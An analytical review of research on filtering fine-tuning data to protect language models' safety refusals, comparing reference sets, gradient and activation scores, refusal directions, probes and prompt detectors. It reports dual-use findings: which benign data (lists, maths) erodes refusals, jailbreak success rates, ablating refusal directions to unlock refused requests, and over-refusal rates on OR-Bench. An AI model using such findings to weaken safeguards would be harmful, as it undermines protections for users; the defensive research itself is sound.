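| FLAN | 22.1% | 17.0% |
| OpenMathInstruct, GSM8K part (maths) | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| WildChat (conversations) | 18.7% | 28.2% |
| CodeAlpaca (code) | 17.3% | 15.5% |
| Aya (multilingual) | 11.7% | 19.2% |
| PersonaHub | 9.2% | 15.5% |
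| NuminaMath (maths) | 7.9% | 15.4% |

WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak contain many refusals, and the gradient filter removed items from them at about twice its overall rate. The content grader did much the same. It reads both the prompt and the answer, so it can mark down a good refusal because of the request being refused. But these rates don't show how many of the removed items were refusals, because WildJailbreak also includes harmless prompts with helpful answers.

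Reddy and colleagues print only one pair of refusals, but the contrast is suggestive. The filter removed a reply to a request about sharing illegal or non-consensual pornography, which reads "I'm sorry, but I can't fulfill this request." It kept a reply to someone who wanted to run a dogfighting event without getting caught. That reply also apologises and declines, but then talks about enjoying time with dogs in a positive and legal way.

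The filter may be discarding weak refusals and keeping good ones. This would fit the results in WildJailbreak, where the removed items were 21% shorter than the kept ones. It would also fit Reddy and colleagues' broader impression that the filter tends to remove direct answers and keep more elaborate ones, although they call these patterns suggestive, not established. But in WildGuardMix, where the filter removed slightly more, the removed items were only 5% shorter.

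On the other reading, the filter discards useful safety data because the subject matter looks harmful. This can happen because, for each layer, the filter multiplies the similarity between the layer's inputs by the similarity between the error signals at its output. A refusal about pornography probably shares much of its input with a harmful answer about pornography. That overlap raises the score if the error signals point even slightly the same way and lowers it if they point in opposite ways. The filter also scores each item against its closest cluster of harmful references, so a refusal is at risk if it resembles just one kind of harm.

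OR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses harmless requests, offers an indirect check on whether the filter removed useful refusals. A model that had lost many of them would probably refuse less across the board. Llama 3.2 1B wrongly refused 67.1% of these requests after filtering and 70.9% without it, while Olmo 2 1B refused 51.1% and 49.5%. Neither difference is large relative to the variation between runs. The filter therefore probably didn't remove refusals that these models depended on, at least when it cut 20% of the data, though it may well have removed some useful ones. A direct test would be to leave WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak whole, filter only the rest of Tulu 3 and retrain. Reddy and colleagues have released a tool that can build such a dataset.

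Leaving out the safe references may also change the length of what a filter removes. LARF picks long answers, possibly because it subtracts short refusals. The one-sided filter tended to remove short items, which were at least 20% shorter than the kept ones in six of the eleven largest parts of Tulu 3 and longer in only two. But the two filters also use different features, models and data. To isolate the effect of the short refusals, someone could rerun LARF with refusals as long as the harmful answers.

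### Safe references that answer other requests

Pairing each harmful answer with a refusal of the same request takes some work, but an experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests why other trusted data may be a poor substitute for the refusals. Comparing harmful answers with unrelated safe data may mostly pick up whether the request is harmful, rather than whether the model complies with it. Zhang and colleagues computed a direction for each of these differences in the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The first, which they call harmfulness perception, separates 100 harmful prompts from 100 harmless Alpaca prompts, with no requests in common. The second, the compliance direction, separates complying answers from refusals to the same prompts. In the model's middle layers, the two directions were almost at right angles.

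They then fine-tuned the model on harmless data and gave it the DirectHarm4 requests. Its activations moved far along the compliance direction but barely along the perception direction. Harmful and harmless prompts also stayed clearly separate in plots of the activations. Their filter focuses on compliance because of these results.

To see what this means for a reference set, suppose in an idealised case that two numbers represent each example. The first is 1 if the request is harmful, and the second is 1 if the answer complies. The harmful references are then at (1, 1). For each choice of safe references, the table shows the vector left after subtracting them from the harmful ones, and the scores that vector gives to two training items. One item is an ordinary helpful answer at (0, 1), and the other is a refusal of a harmful request at (1, 0).

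| Safe references | Difference vector | Helpful answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of the same requests | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Helpful answers to harmless requests | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Refusals of harmless requests | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| None | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The second row is the worst case. The harmful and safe examples both contain compliance, so the subtraction cancels it and leaves the harmful subject. The filter then selects by subject and would remove refusals of harmful requests first. If the safe examples are refusals of harmless requests, the subject stays in the vector and the subtraction gains nothing over a one-sided score. Real activations are much less tidy than this, and the near right angle between the two directions comes from one model. How far the same reasoning applies to gradients is an open question.

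SEAL comes closest to a real test because its safe set consists of ordinary instructions with answers, although it uses them as a training target instead of subtracting them. Li and colleagues fine-tuned on the 1,000 items that SEAL ranked most dangerous and on the 1,000 it ranked safest. They report the same ASR for both groups, to two decimal places, in all 18 combinations of model, dataset and test. Two different training sets are very unlikely to produce identical results, so one set of figures is probably a copy of the other, and the comparison can't show whether SEAL's safe set helps separate dangerous items from safe ones.

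## How many reference examples are enough?

He and colleagues consider ten harmful references enough to find damaging items in a much larger dataset. Their only evidence about the number of references is a side experiment in which ten did far better than five. They didn't test more than ten, so the experiment can't show that ten are enough.

### Five references against ten

The experiment used the two-sided gradient score with both styles of safe reference. As before, He and colleagues fine-tuned on the 100 items at each end of the ranking. The harm rating is the average of GPT-3.5's scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

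| Harmful references | Top 100, harm rating | Top 100, ASR | Bottom 100, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.77 | 17.1% | 6.0% |
| 10 | 3.36 | 54.8% | 6.5% |

With five references, the top 100 items did little more damage than random ones, which gave 13.0% on Alpaca and 8.2% on Dolly in the main experiments. The bottom 100 gave about 6% either way, but random items already give results so close to that figure that a difference would have been hard to detect. The safe references answer the same requests as the harmful ones, so halving one set presumably halved the other too.

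The size of the effect is uncertain because He and colleagues don't name the dataset for this experiment or report the spread between runs, and the figures look like single runs. AdvBench has 520 requests, so the ASR from one run must be a multiple of 1/520, and only about half of all percentages with one decimal place can result from rounding such a multiple. All ten ASR figures in this experiment and the one beside it, on training settings, are possible single-run results. If they were averages over five runs, the chance of this would be only about 1 in 700.

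If these are single runs, noise could explain a good part of the gap between five and ten references. In the main experiments, which used ten references, the standard deviation between runs was 5.5 points on Alpaca and 17.4 on Dolly. If the five-reference results vary as much, the 37.7-point gap is nearly five standard errors if the comparison used Alpaca, but only about 1.5 if it used Dolly. It may well have used Dolly, because the ten-reference figure of 54.8% is closer to the main result for Dolly (53.3%) than to the one for Alpaca (66.5%). A different set of five requests might also have done better or worse.

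### A simple model of size

Suppose each reference's feature vector is the sum of a common part shared by all harmful examples, a category part shared by all examples of one kind of harm, and an individual part. The filter needs the common part, so it averages the references to reduce the other two.

Write T for the variance of the category part (its average squared length) and S for the variance of the individual part. If n examples are spread evenly over k categories, the expected squared distance between their average and the common part is

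error = T/k + S/n

The average of k independent category parts has 1/k the variance of one category part, and the average of n individual parts has 1/n the variance of one individual part. The variances of the two averages add because the averages are independent.

The table uses T = 1 and S = 4, so examples within a category differ more than the categories do. Only the direction of the average affects the ranking, so the last column gives the average's approximate cosine similarity to the common part, assuming the common part has length 1. This is 1/√(1 + error), because random errors in a space with very many dimensions are almost at right angles to any fixed direction.

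| References | Error | Cosine with the common part |
|---|---|---|
| 5 from one category | 1.80 | 0.60 |
| 10 from one category | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| 100 from one category | 1.04 | 0.70 |
| 10 from ten categories | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 100 from fifteen categories | 0.11 | 0.95 |

Starting from ten examples of one category, adding 90 more reduces the error by about a quarter, while using one example from each of ten categories instead reduces it by almost two thirds. Adding examples to the same categories shrinks only the S/n term of the error. The two terms are equal when each category has S/T examples, which is four here. With many more than four examples per category, only new categories reduce the error much.

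The values of T and S are invented for illustration. The model assumes that a common part exists, that the categories are a random sample of the harms that matter, that all categories are equally varied, and that the examples are independent. Ten rewordings of one request are not independent and would help little more than one. T is probably smaller for a two-sided filter than for a one-sided filter, because a two-sided filter's vectors are differences between harmful and safe answers, and the subtraction cancels much of the subject. Anyone who runs a filter could estimate T and S from the reference features it already computes.

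The model predicts a much smaller gain from doubling the references than was measured in the experiment. With these numbers, going from five to ten examples of one category raises the cosine from 0.60 to 0.65, and no choice of T and S would raise it by more than a factor of √2 (about 1.4). The measured ASR tripled. ASR may respond steeply to small changes in direction, because the filter picks only 100 items out of many thousands and a slight rotation can replace many of them. Part of the measured gap may also be due to chance.

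### Does a single category give a cleaner average?

He and colleagues speculate that taking all their harmful references from one category, illegal activities, makes the average less noisy and more informative than an average over diverse harms. They did not compare this set with a mixed one.

In the model, drawing all ten examples from a single category makes the average more repeatable but less accurate. Averages of ten examples of illegal activities vary between draws with a variance of S/n = 0.4, compared with 0.5 for ten examples from ten random categories. But they vary around the centre of illegal activities, which is some distance from the common part. Including that distance, the error is 1.4 for the single category and 0.5 for the mixed set.

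The conjecture could still be right if the categories hardly differ and the chosen one is unusually uniform. With T = 0.1, the mixed set has an error of 0.41, and a single category does better if its individual variance is below 3.1 instead of the usual 4. The conjecture could also be right if the chosen category happens to lie near the common part. With T = 1, its squared distance from the common part would have to be below 0.1, a tenth of the typical value.

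The model itself could also be wrong, because different harms may share no useful direction. Their vectors would then partly cancel when averaged, and examples from the one category that ordinary training data happens to resemble would work better than any mixture. That category could plausibly be illegal activities, since answers to such requests are often step-by-step instructions, and list-style answers were among the most damaging items in Alpaca. If so, illegal activities would be a good choice for Alpaca because of the format of the answers, but might be a poor one for a dataset with few lists.

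### A defence that needs only one

Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, tested the size of the reference set more carefully, although their method is a training defence and removes no data. During fine-tuning, an extra loss term penalises changes from the original model's final internal state on a few harmful prompts, which serve as the references and need no answers.

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful, then gave it 1,000 harmful prompts it had not seen. A moderation model rated 67.8% of the responses harmful without the defence and about 6% with a single reference prompt. They tested each number of reference prompts with three random draws and reported the mean and range. They chose eight prompts, drawn from a pool of 24, because using 16 or more lengthened training by 18% to 39% for little added benefit.

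In the model above, a single reference has an error of T + S = 5, which would make it almost useless. The defence can work with one reference because it doesn't estimate an average. It keeps the language model's state on one harmful prompt fixed, and the states on other harmful prompts seem to stay fixed too. Lu and colleagues found that unseen harmful prompts had a mean squared distance of 2.5 from a reference prompt about making a bomb, compared with 6.8 for harmless prompts. All the harmless prompts were film-review sentences from SST-2, so some of that gap may reflect the type of text and not its harmfulness.

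A data filter has a harder job because it must rank harmless-looking items, and types of such items differ by only a few hundredths in their similarity to harmful gradients. The success of a single prompt in this defence is therefore weak evidence of how many references a filter needs.

### Sets of 100

Li and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both use 100 pairs of harmful and safe answers. Some of Li and colleagues' 20 category labels repeat or overlap ("Illegal Activities" appears twice, alongside "Illegal Activity"), so their set covers perhaps 15 kinds of harm. If the model is roughly right, spreading 100 examples across that many kinds is sensible. But neither group varies the number, so their results don't show whether 100 examples work better than ten or 50.

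The number of pairs also affects the layer scores in Zhang and colleagues' filter, DataShield, because it tests each layer's compliance vector on the same 100 pairs that produced it. With few examples and many dimensions, this inflates every layer's score. If activations were pure noise with 4,096 independent entries (the width of Llama 3 8B), two random groups of 100 would score about 0.95 out of 1.

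The real inflation should be much smaller, because activations vary mainly along far fewer directions and DataShield uses different tokens for the vector and for the layer score. The layer choice also seems sound, since it nearly matches LARF's, which doesn't depend on the references. A fresh set of pairs would still give a fairer layer score.

### Very large sets

Computing features for a large reference set takes little time. Reddy and colleagues processed all of Tulu 3 in 61 minutes on eight GPUs. At that rate, their 43,469 unsafe reference answers would add about three minutes.

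Checking the reference examples takes the most time. Someone could read 100 pairs in a morning, but at a minute each, the 112,000 safe examples that Shen and colleagues used for SEAL would take 47 working weeks. Li and colleagues attribute SEAL's poor results in their tests to examples in this set that degrade safety. However, they did not inspect the set, and the figures they report for SEAL are duplicated, so they are not evidence for or against this explanation.

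Shen and colleagues' description of their experiments gives the objection some support. In the main experiments, the data to be filtered mixed 90,000 ordinary instructions from a public collection called SlimOrca with 22,000 potentially unsafe items from Anthropic's red-teaming data. The safe set also came from SlimOrca, and the main text doesn't mention screening it for examples that weaken refusals. Such a set may be good enough to separate red-teaming data from ordinary instructions, which is easier than finding harmless-looking items that do damage.

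Shen and colleagues also used SEAL to filter 49,900 harmless instructions, with 49,900 items from a cleaned version of Alpaca as the safe set. Fine-tuning on the original version weakens refusals. GPT-4 judged responses to harmful requests from HEx-PHI, a safety benchmark. It preferred the responses of the model trained on SEAL's selection to those of a model trained on all the data 52.58% of the time. For a model trained on a random 90% of the data, the figure was 53.48%. The filter may have failed to beat random selection because the safe set was impure or because SEAL removed only 10% of the data.

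Wrong examples in a reference set add an error that depends on their share of the set, not on its size. If a fraction p of the references are wrong, and their average lies a distance D from the average of the right ones, the overall average moves by pD. This adds p²D² to the error. With p = 10% and D = 2, the extra error is 0.04, which equals S/n in the model above for 100 references. With 10,000 references, S/n falls to 0.0004, but the extra error is still 0.04. Past a certain point, then, checking the examples is more useful than adding new ones.

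Reddy and colleagues average only within clusters, so sampling error depends on the number of references in each cluster. With 100 equal clusters, each would have about 435. Clustering could also make mislabelled examples more harmful. If 1% of the 43,469 answers were wrongly labelled unsafe, they would carry only 1% of the weight in a plain average. But with clustering, those 435 or so answers could form their own cluster. Each training item takes the score of its closest cluster, so harmless items that resembled them would score as highly as dangerous ones.

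Reddy and colleagues also used far more reference examples than the original ten requests when they reran He and colleagues' averaging method. Filtering Tulu 3 this way, instead of removing the same amount at random, lowered the attack success rate with optimised suffixes from 52.0% to 46.3% on Qwen 3 1.7B and from 40.0% to 35.3% on Llama 3.2 1B, in each case by about two standard errors. It made almost no difference on Olmo 2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. Without a ten-request version on the same data, we can't tell whether the larger set helped, but a large set clearly didn't guarantee a useful filter.

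## Does a filter built from one kind of harm miss others?

If every harmful reference in a filter is about illegal activities, the filter may miss training items that are equally damaging in other ways. It may also protect the model's refusals of illegal requests better than its refusals of, say, hate speech. One experiment that varied the category of the references suggests that filters do miss such items. The evidence on uneven protection is indirect and comes mostly from studies of how models represent different harms.

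### Hate speech instead of illegal activities

The table compares He and colleagues' side experiment with hate-speech references to their main result with illegal-activities references. Both rows use the two-sided gradient score with both styles of refusal. ASR is for Llama-2-7B-Chat on AdvBench, averaged over five runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Harmful references | Top 100, ASR | Bottom 100, ASR |
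|---|---|---|
| Illegal activities | 66.5% (5.5) | 3.8% (1.3) |
| Hate speech | 40.2% (12.2) | 11.1% (7.7) |

With hate-speech references, the filter found less damaging data. The items it ranked safest did about as much damage as random Alpaca items, which gave 13.0%.

This comparison is valid only if both rows used the same dataset. The illegal-activities row is for Alpaca, and the hate-speech row probably is too. If so, the 26-point gap between the top groups is more than four standard errors. If the hate-speech row used Dolly, the matching illegal-activities figure would be 53.3%, and the gap would be 13 points, which could easily be noise. Each row also rests on a single draw of ten requests, so the particular requests drawn could explain the gap just as well as the category does.

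Changing the references also changed the kind of data at the top of the ranking. The top 100 Alpaca items included 45 requests for lists when ranked with the illegal-activities references, and 32 maths questions or unit conversions when ranked with the hate-speech references. The hate-speech selections include requests to add 2 and 6, work out an average word length and name three planets.

Both maths and list items are dangerous. When He and colleagues used keywords such as "Calculate" to find 100 maths items in Alpaca and fine-tuned on them, the ASR was 56.3%, compared with 39.4% for 100 list items found the same way. So the hate-speech references did no better than a keyword search for maths, while the illegal-activities references did much better than a keyword search for lists. A developer who filtered Alpaca with one reference set would probably leave in much of the damaging data that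 the other set catches, although the paper doesn't report how much the two flagged sets overlap.

### The form of the answers

The two groups of reference answers may differ in form as well as subject, and the filter may be responding to the form, though nobody has tested this on these references. Step-by-step answers about crime are likely to open with "1.", while an answer to a request for a hateful joke can just be the joke. Because the score uses only ten tokens of each answer, the style of the opening may count for a lot. If so, the filter would match numbered lists to the answers about crime and short direct replies to the hateful ones.

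The printed selections fit this explanation. All five Alpaca items selected with hate-speech references have one-line answers, and three of the five selected with illegal-activities references are numbered lists.

A reference set that covers many kinds of harm can also favour lists. Li and colleagues used references from about 15 kinds of harm. Of the 1,000 Alpaca items that their filter, LARF, ranked highest, 516 had point-by-point answers on Llama 3, 872 on Llama 3.1 and 558 on Qwen2.5, compared with 276 in an average thousand. Perhaps most harmful answers are instructions whatever the kind of harm, or perhaps long lists push a model towards compliance whichever references the filter uses. He and colleagues' 45 lists in 100 are also less striking given that more than a quarter of Alpaca's answers may be lists, though the two studies count lists differently.

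If form matters this much, the number of harm categories is a poor measure of how varied a reference set is. Examples from twenty categories could produce much the same filter as examples from one if all the answers are written as numbered steps.

### What an overall success rate can hide

He and colleagues argue that references from one category are already effective, because ASR rose sharply on AdvBench, whose requests come from different categories. But that ASR is a single average over 520 requests. If 400 of them were about crime and 120 were about other harms, a model that answered 80% of the crime requests and 20% of the others would have an overall ASR of 66.2%, almost exactly the measured figure. That model would still refuse most requests outside crime, and a filter that found only this data might have missed data that weakens the other refusals.

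The paper doesn't break AdvBench down by topic, but it prints answers to five of the requests, which are about stealing an identity, manipulating people, setting up a fake shop to steal card details, infiltrating a government agency for a terrorist group, and cyberbullying. Most of these are crimes, and none asks for hate speech. Five requests are a tiny sample, but if the others are similar, testing on AdvBench favours illegal-activities references, which could account for part of the 26-point gap. The gradient score estimates how training on an item changes the model's loss on the reference answers, so the fairest test of hate-speech references would use hateful requests.

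### Which refusals weaken

Li and colleagues measured attack success rate (ASR) by harm category. They fine-tuned three models on the 1,000 Alpaca items that LARF ranked highest, then tested each model on three sets of harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, with Llama Guard 3 as judge. ASR rose markedly for adult content, political campaigning, disinformation and phishing, but did not change significantly for physical harm or illegal activities.

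These differences don't track the number of reference pairs in each category. Illegal activities are the most common subject, with 15 of the 100 pairs under three nearly identical labels. Physical harm has five pairs, as many as adult content or political campaigning. So a category can have many references and still show no clear change in ASR when a model trains on the flagged data.

A likelier explanation is that models refuse some harms more firmly than others even before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning breaks the weakest refusals first. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives this some support. Of the 11 harm categories in a public set of questions, it kept the seven that models refused more than 80% of the time. Those seven include physical harm and illegal activity but not political campaigning. However, they also include adult content, one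 of the categories where LARF's flagged data raised ASR.

DirectHarm4, one of the three test sets, covers malware, drugs, phishing and disinformation, chosen because fine-tuned models are especially likely to answer such requests. Training on the Alpaca items that LARF flagged raised the ASR of Llama 3 on this set from 11.25% to 52%. If the four categories are equally large, the model could reach 52% by answering about half the requests in each, or by answering almost all those about phishing and disinformation and almost none about malware and drugs.

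The category results are hard to assess because Li and colleagues present them as radar charts without giving the numbers and don't describe a significance test. Real changes can go unnoticed in small categories. For example, if ASR rises from 10% to 30% in a category with 30 requests, the difference is only about two standard errors. The charts also lack a control using random Alpaca items, so they can't show whether LARF's flagged data weakens these refusals more than any other Alpaca data would.

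### Do different harms share a direction?

A filter built on one harm can protect refusals of another only if the model's internal representations of the two refusals overlap. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. For each of 11 types of prompt that a model should decline, they averaged the activations for 32 prompts and subtracted the average for 32 harmless prompts, which gives one direction per type. The table shows some of the cosine similarities between these directions for Gemma-2-9B-IT.

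| Type of request | Cosine with hate speech | Cosine with crime |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 1 | 0.917 |
| Inappropriate topics | 0.862 | 0.809 |
| Unqualified professional advice | 0.746 | 0.795 |
| Broad mix of harmful requests | 0.695 | 0.734 |
| Requests with missing information | 0.415 | 0.402 |

The hate-speech and crime directions differ about as much as two estimates of the same direction, judged by a separate check from Joad and colleagues. They split one kind of data into halves and found that the directions from the two halves had a mean cosine of 0.92.

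The cosines probably overstate the similarity, because these directions come from subtracting the same pool of harmless prompts. Any oddity of those prompts appears in every direction. The source of the harmful prompts may also affect the cosines. The hate-speech, crime, inappropriate-topics and advice prompts all come from one benchmark, SorryBench, while the broad mix comes from a different dataset. The hate-speech direction is closer to the advice direction than to the broad-mix direction.

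A little algebra shows what a cosine like this could mean for a filter. Write the reference vector for illegal activities as c + a and the one for hate speech as c + b, where c is common to both and a and b are specific to each. A filter built on illegal activities gives a training item x the score x · (c + a). The item's effect on hate-speech refusals is roughly x · (c + b), so the filter ignores whatever the item does along b. Suppose that c has length 1, that a and b have length t, and that all three are at right angles. The cosine between the two reference vectors is then

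cosine = 1/(1 + t²)

A cosine of 0.917 gives t = 0.3. An item of length 1 that pushes only along b would then do 0.3 units of damage to hate-speech refusals but score zero, while one of the same length that pushes only along c would do 1 unit of damage and score 1. The filter would miss some damaging items, but the worst ones would rank high. With a cosine of 0.7, the missed item would do 0.65 units of damage. With a cosine of 0.25, it would do 1.7 units, more than the item the filter catches. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) reports a cosine of 0.25 between Gemma's directions for harmful requests and for questions about its own system prompt. The directions for different harms are probably much closer than that.

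Similar directions can still have quite different effects. Joad and colleagues removed one direction at a time from each model's activations and counted how many previously refused requests the model then answered. The table gives the results for requests about safety and content policy, including some of the same type as the prompts used to find the direction. The mixed directions come from prompts drawn from all 11 types, and their figures are averages over five draws.

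| Model | Hate speech | Crime | Mixed | Mixed, short questions with blunt refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.8B-Chat | 15.1% | 83.7% | 85.4% | 88.4% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 6.3% | 57.0% | 36.7% | 56.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 0.6% | 17.8% | 57.4% | 96.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 9.6% | 34.3% | 30.0% | 72.7% |

(The Llama 3 row uses requests that a Qwen model had refused, so Llama 3 may have answered some of them anyway.)

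Removing the crime direction unlocked more requests than removing the hate-speech direction on all four models, even though the two directions are nearly parallel on Gemma. He and colleagues' filter also did better with references about illegal activities than with references about hate speech. The methods, models and data differ, so the agreement could be a coincidence, but it is some reason to think hate speech is a poor choice if all the references must come from one category.

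Mixing the types of harm didn't reliably help. The mixed direction was far better than the crime direction on Gemma, clearly worse on Qwen-7B and about the same on the other two models. Its results also varied a lot between draws: on Qwen-7B, the share of all test requests unlocked ranged from about 17% to 64%.

The form of the prompts mattered more. When Joad and colleagues drew from the same 11 types but chose short questions that the model refused bluntly, the share of requests unlocked rose from 57.4% to 96.2% on Gemma and from 30.0% to 72.7% on Llama 3. On Gemma, removing the direction computed from an ordinary set of 32 harmful prompts in WildGuardMix unlocked 2.5% of the requests, compared with 95.7% for a curated set of the same size from the same dataset.

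Adding a direction generalises far more easily than removing one. Gemma refused all 200 test prompts, half of them harmless, when either the hate-speech or the crime direction was added at high strength. The harms therefore seem to share a general push towards refusal, but a model can apparently lose one direction and still refuse by other means. If fine-tuning data can also weaken these mechanisms separately, a filter built on one harm may catch only part of the damage.

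### Do detectors trained on some harms catch others?

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained 55 probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each learned to tell ten prompts about one narrow harm, such as employment scams or weapons, from ten harmless Alpaca prompts. Accuracy on held-out data averaged 90%. The 55 probe directions were nearly parallel. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of their combined squared length.

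This suggests that the direction learned from one harm could work for the others, which would help a filter whose references come from a single category. But all the probes were trained with the same kind of harmless prompt, from Alpaca, so they may share only a direction that separates Alpaca prompts from other text. The weapons probe and the data-theft probe, read at different layers, have nine of their ten highest-scoring words in common, including "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "the", which have no obvious connection to either harm.

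The probes also did much worse on unfamiliar data. Shah and colleagues combined all 55 into one detector, which took the highest score from any probe, and tested how well it separated harmful requests in HarmBench from school maths problems in GSM8K. Accuracy averaged 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Covering 55 kinds of harm was therefore not enough to make a detector work on harmful requests from another source. Because the test pooled all the probes, it doesn't show whether a probe for one harm catches another.

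Other studies of probes found similar failures. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which probes for malicious inputs scored above 98% on familiar data but had learned trigger words and instruction patterns, and failed to generalise. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), probes distinguished harmful from harmless requests well across broad sets, but lost much of that ability on matched requests, where harmful help and legitimate analysis concern the same material. These probes also relied on the subject, though the test changed the purpose of requests within a subject and did not introduce a new kind of harm.

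### From detecting requests to filtering training data

A filter has to judge how training on an item would change the model, which isn't necessary for recognising a harmful request.

The directions that Joad and colleagues and Shah and colleagues measured also come from a different contrast, between harmful prompts and unrelated harmless ones. A two-sided filter with paired refusals should cancel much of what is specific to hate speech or fraud, which would make a and b smaller in the algebra above. It should then depend less on the category of its references than the work on detectors suggests. However, He and colleagues used a two-sided filter for their hate-speech experiment and still got a different kind of flagged data. Either some dependence on category remains after the subtraction, or their two sets of ten differed in some other way, such as the form of the answers.

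One-sided filters are probably more likely to miss kinds of harm that their reference examples don't cover, though the broad, clustered references in Reddy and colleagues' filter may make up for this.

Both kinds of filter seem likely to learn surface features that their harmful examples share. A probe can learn trigger words this way, and a filter can learn numbered lists. Adding new categories of harm won't fix this if the new answers look like the old ones.

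### Filters aimed at one harm

Some developers might want a narrow filter, for example one aimed mainly at fraud for a bank or at dangerous medical advice for a hospital. Li and colleagues mention DABUF, a 2025 method by Pan, Shi, Zhao and Ma that filters out data that causes jailbreaks or bias. It uses data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour back to its training examples. A biased answer often has nothing to do with refusing, so there is no particular reason to expect a filter that compares complying answers with refusals to find data that makes a model more biased. Bias probably needs its own reference examples.

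Reddy and colleagues propose a way to make their filter target a single kind of harm. The reference answers from SafeRLHF are labeled by kind of harm, so the filter can give each training item the label of its closest reference. A team building a medical assistant could then remove only the items labeled "Endangering Public Health". The proposal is untested. Reddy and colleagues measured only general safety, not specific harms, which they list as a limitation.

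The method may be wrong to assume that an item close to a dangerous medical answer will mainly weaken refusals of dangerous medical requests. He and colleagues' hate-speech references picked out arithmetic examples, which seem unlikely to make a model hateful in particular. In LARF's test, illegal activities had the most references, but the attack success rate (ASR) for that category did not change significantly.

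A one-sided filter can also flag items for their subject alone. In the medical example, it might remove sound answers about medicine, which are the data the assistant most needs.

None of these studies measured how well a filter built from one kind of harm protects refusals of the others. He and colleagues built filters from a single category but report ASR only for AdvBench as a whole. Li and colleagues report ASR by category, but their references cover nearly all the categories in their test sets. Reddy and colleagues used a broad reference set and a general test of safety. For now, a developer worried about a particular harm should measure ASR on requests about that harm, however the references are labeled.

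## Does it matter who wrote the examples and which model reads them?

Each filter uses the gradients or activations of a reading model to turn the reference examples into features, and changing that model can turn a good ranking into a bad one. The effect of who wrote the reference answers is less clear, because nobody has compared different writers' answers to the same harmful requests.

### Who wrote the answers

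| Filter | Harmful answers | Refusals | Reading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Pure-Bad, from Anthropic's red-teaming data | An aligned model such as Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
| Li and colleagues | An uncensored model, via the Circuit Breaker data | Circuit Breaker data | The model that will be fine-tuned |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pure-Bad | Author not stated | The model that will be fine-tuned |
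| Reddy and colleagues | SafeRLHF | None | Qwen 3 0.6B |

Two of these filters use Pure-Bad, so agreement between them wouldn't show that the source is unimportant. The harmful answers in Pure-Bad probably came from the model that Anthropic's red-teamers were attacking, which may have complied only briefly or in part. An uncensored model rarely or never refuses, and it usually complies in full.

### Style that doesn't cancel

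Subtracting the safe references removes whatever the two sets of answers share. If one model wrote the harmful answers and another wrote the refusals, the differences between the two models' writing styles remain. The filter may then favour training items that merely resemble the first model's style.

Length is the easiest such difference to check. Li and colleagues found that LARF's 1,000 highest-ranked items were longer than average in each of five datasets, on all three models they studied. With Llama 3, the highest-ranked items in Dolly averaged 320 tokens, compared with 75 for the whole dataset and 14 for the 1,000 lowest-ranked items. Zhang and colleagues, whose harmful answers came from a different source, also found that their filter flagged long answers in Dolly. It flagged many brainstorming and open-ended questions but few classification questions, which often need only a word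 or two.

The preference for length therefore remains when the harmful answers come from a different source. It may still be caused by the short refusals that both filters subtract.

The author also affects how surprising an answer is to the reading model, and a gradient depends heavily on surprise. Suppose a model refuses a request with probability 0.99 and complies with probability 0.01. The model computes these probabilities from two raw scores, called logits. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is the list of probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the entry for the answer in the example:

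- refusal: (0.99 − 1, 0.01) = (−0.01, 0.01)
- compliance: (0.99, 0.01 − 1) = (0.99, −0.99)

The refusal and compliance gradients point in opposite directions, but the compliance gradient is 99 times as long. Refusals that the reading model wrote itself would therefore hardly affect a score built from raw gradients. He and colleagues scale the gradients first, which gives the refusals much more weight.

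If another model wrote the refusals, the reading model might assign their wording a low probability even where it would have refused too. The gradient would then point partly towards the other model's phrasing. Refusals written by the reading model itself should avoid this, but no study has compared the two kinds of refusal.

### Plain requests and jailbreak prompts

A jailbreak prompt disguises a harmful request, for instance as role-play, to get past a model's refusals. Such prompts could replace plain harmful requests as reference examples. The closest evidence comes from detectors that screen users' prompts rather than training data.

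*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang et al., 2024) uses two unsafe reference prompts, each followed by the answer "Sure" and read by Llama-2-7B-Chat. It uses two safe prompts only to help choose which parameters to compare. For each row and column of parameters, the method measures how similar each prompt's gradient is to the average unsafe gradient. It keeps the rows and columns where the average cosine similarity is more than 1 higher for the unsafe prompts than for the safe ones. Since cosine similarity can't exceed 1, the safe gradients must on average point away from the unsafe ones in the rows and columns it keeps. About 12% of rows and 4% of columns pass.

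GradSafe beat Llama Guard, a classifier trained on about 10,000 examples, on two sets of test prompts. But Xie and colleagues use "unsafe" and "jailbreak" interchangeably, so their results don't show which kind of prompt works better as a reference.

*Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models* (2025) tested a related detector with one to six pairs of references, drawn five times from GradSafe's pool. Its results on XSTest, a set of short safe and unsafe prompts, had a standard deviation below 1%. The detector was therefore stable when the references changed within one pool, but this doesn't show whether it would be stable with other kinds of references. *Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (2026) warns that fixed references may miss prompt styles they don't include.

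Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, found such a failure when they applied GradSafe to conversations, with Llama 3.1 8B as the reading model. They measured it by AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. For example, if two attacks score 5 and 2 and two harmless conversations score 4 and 1, the attack scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

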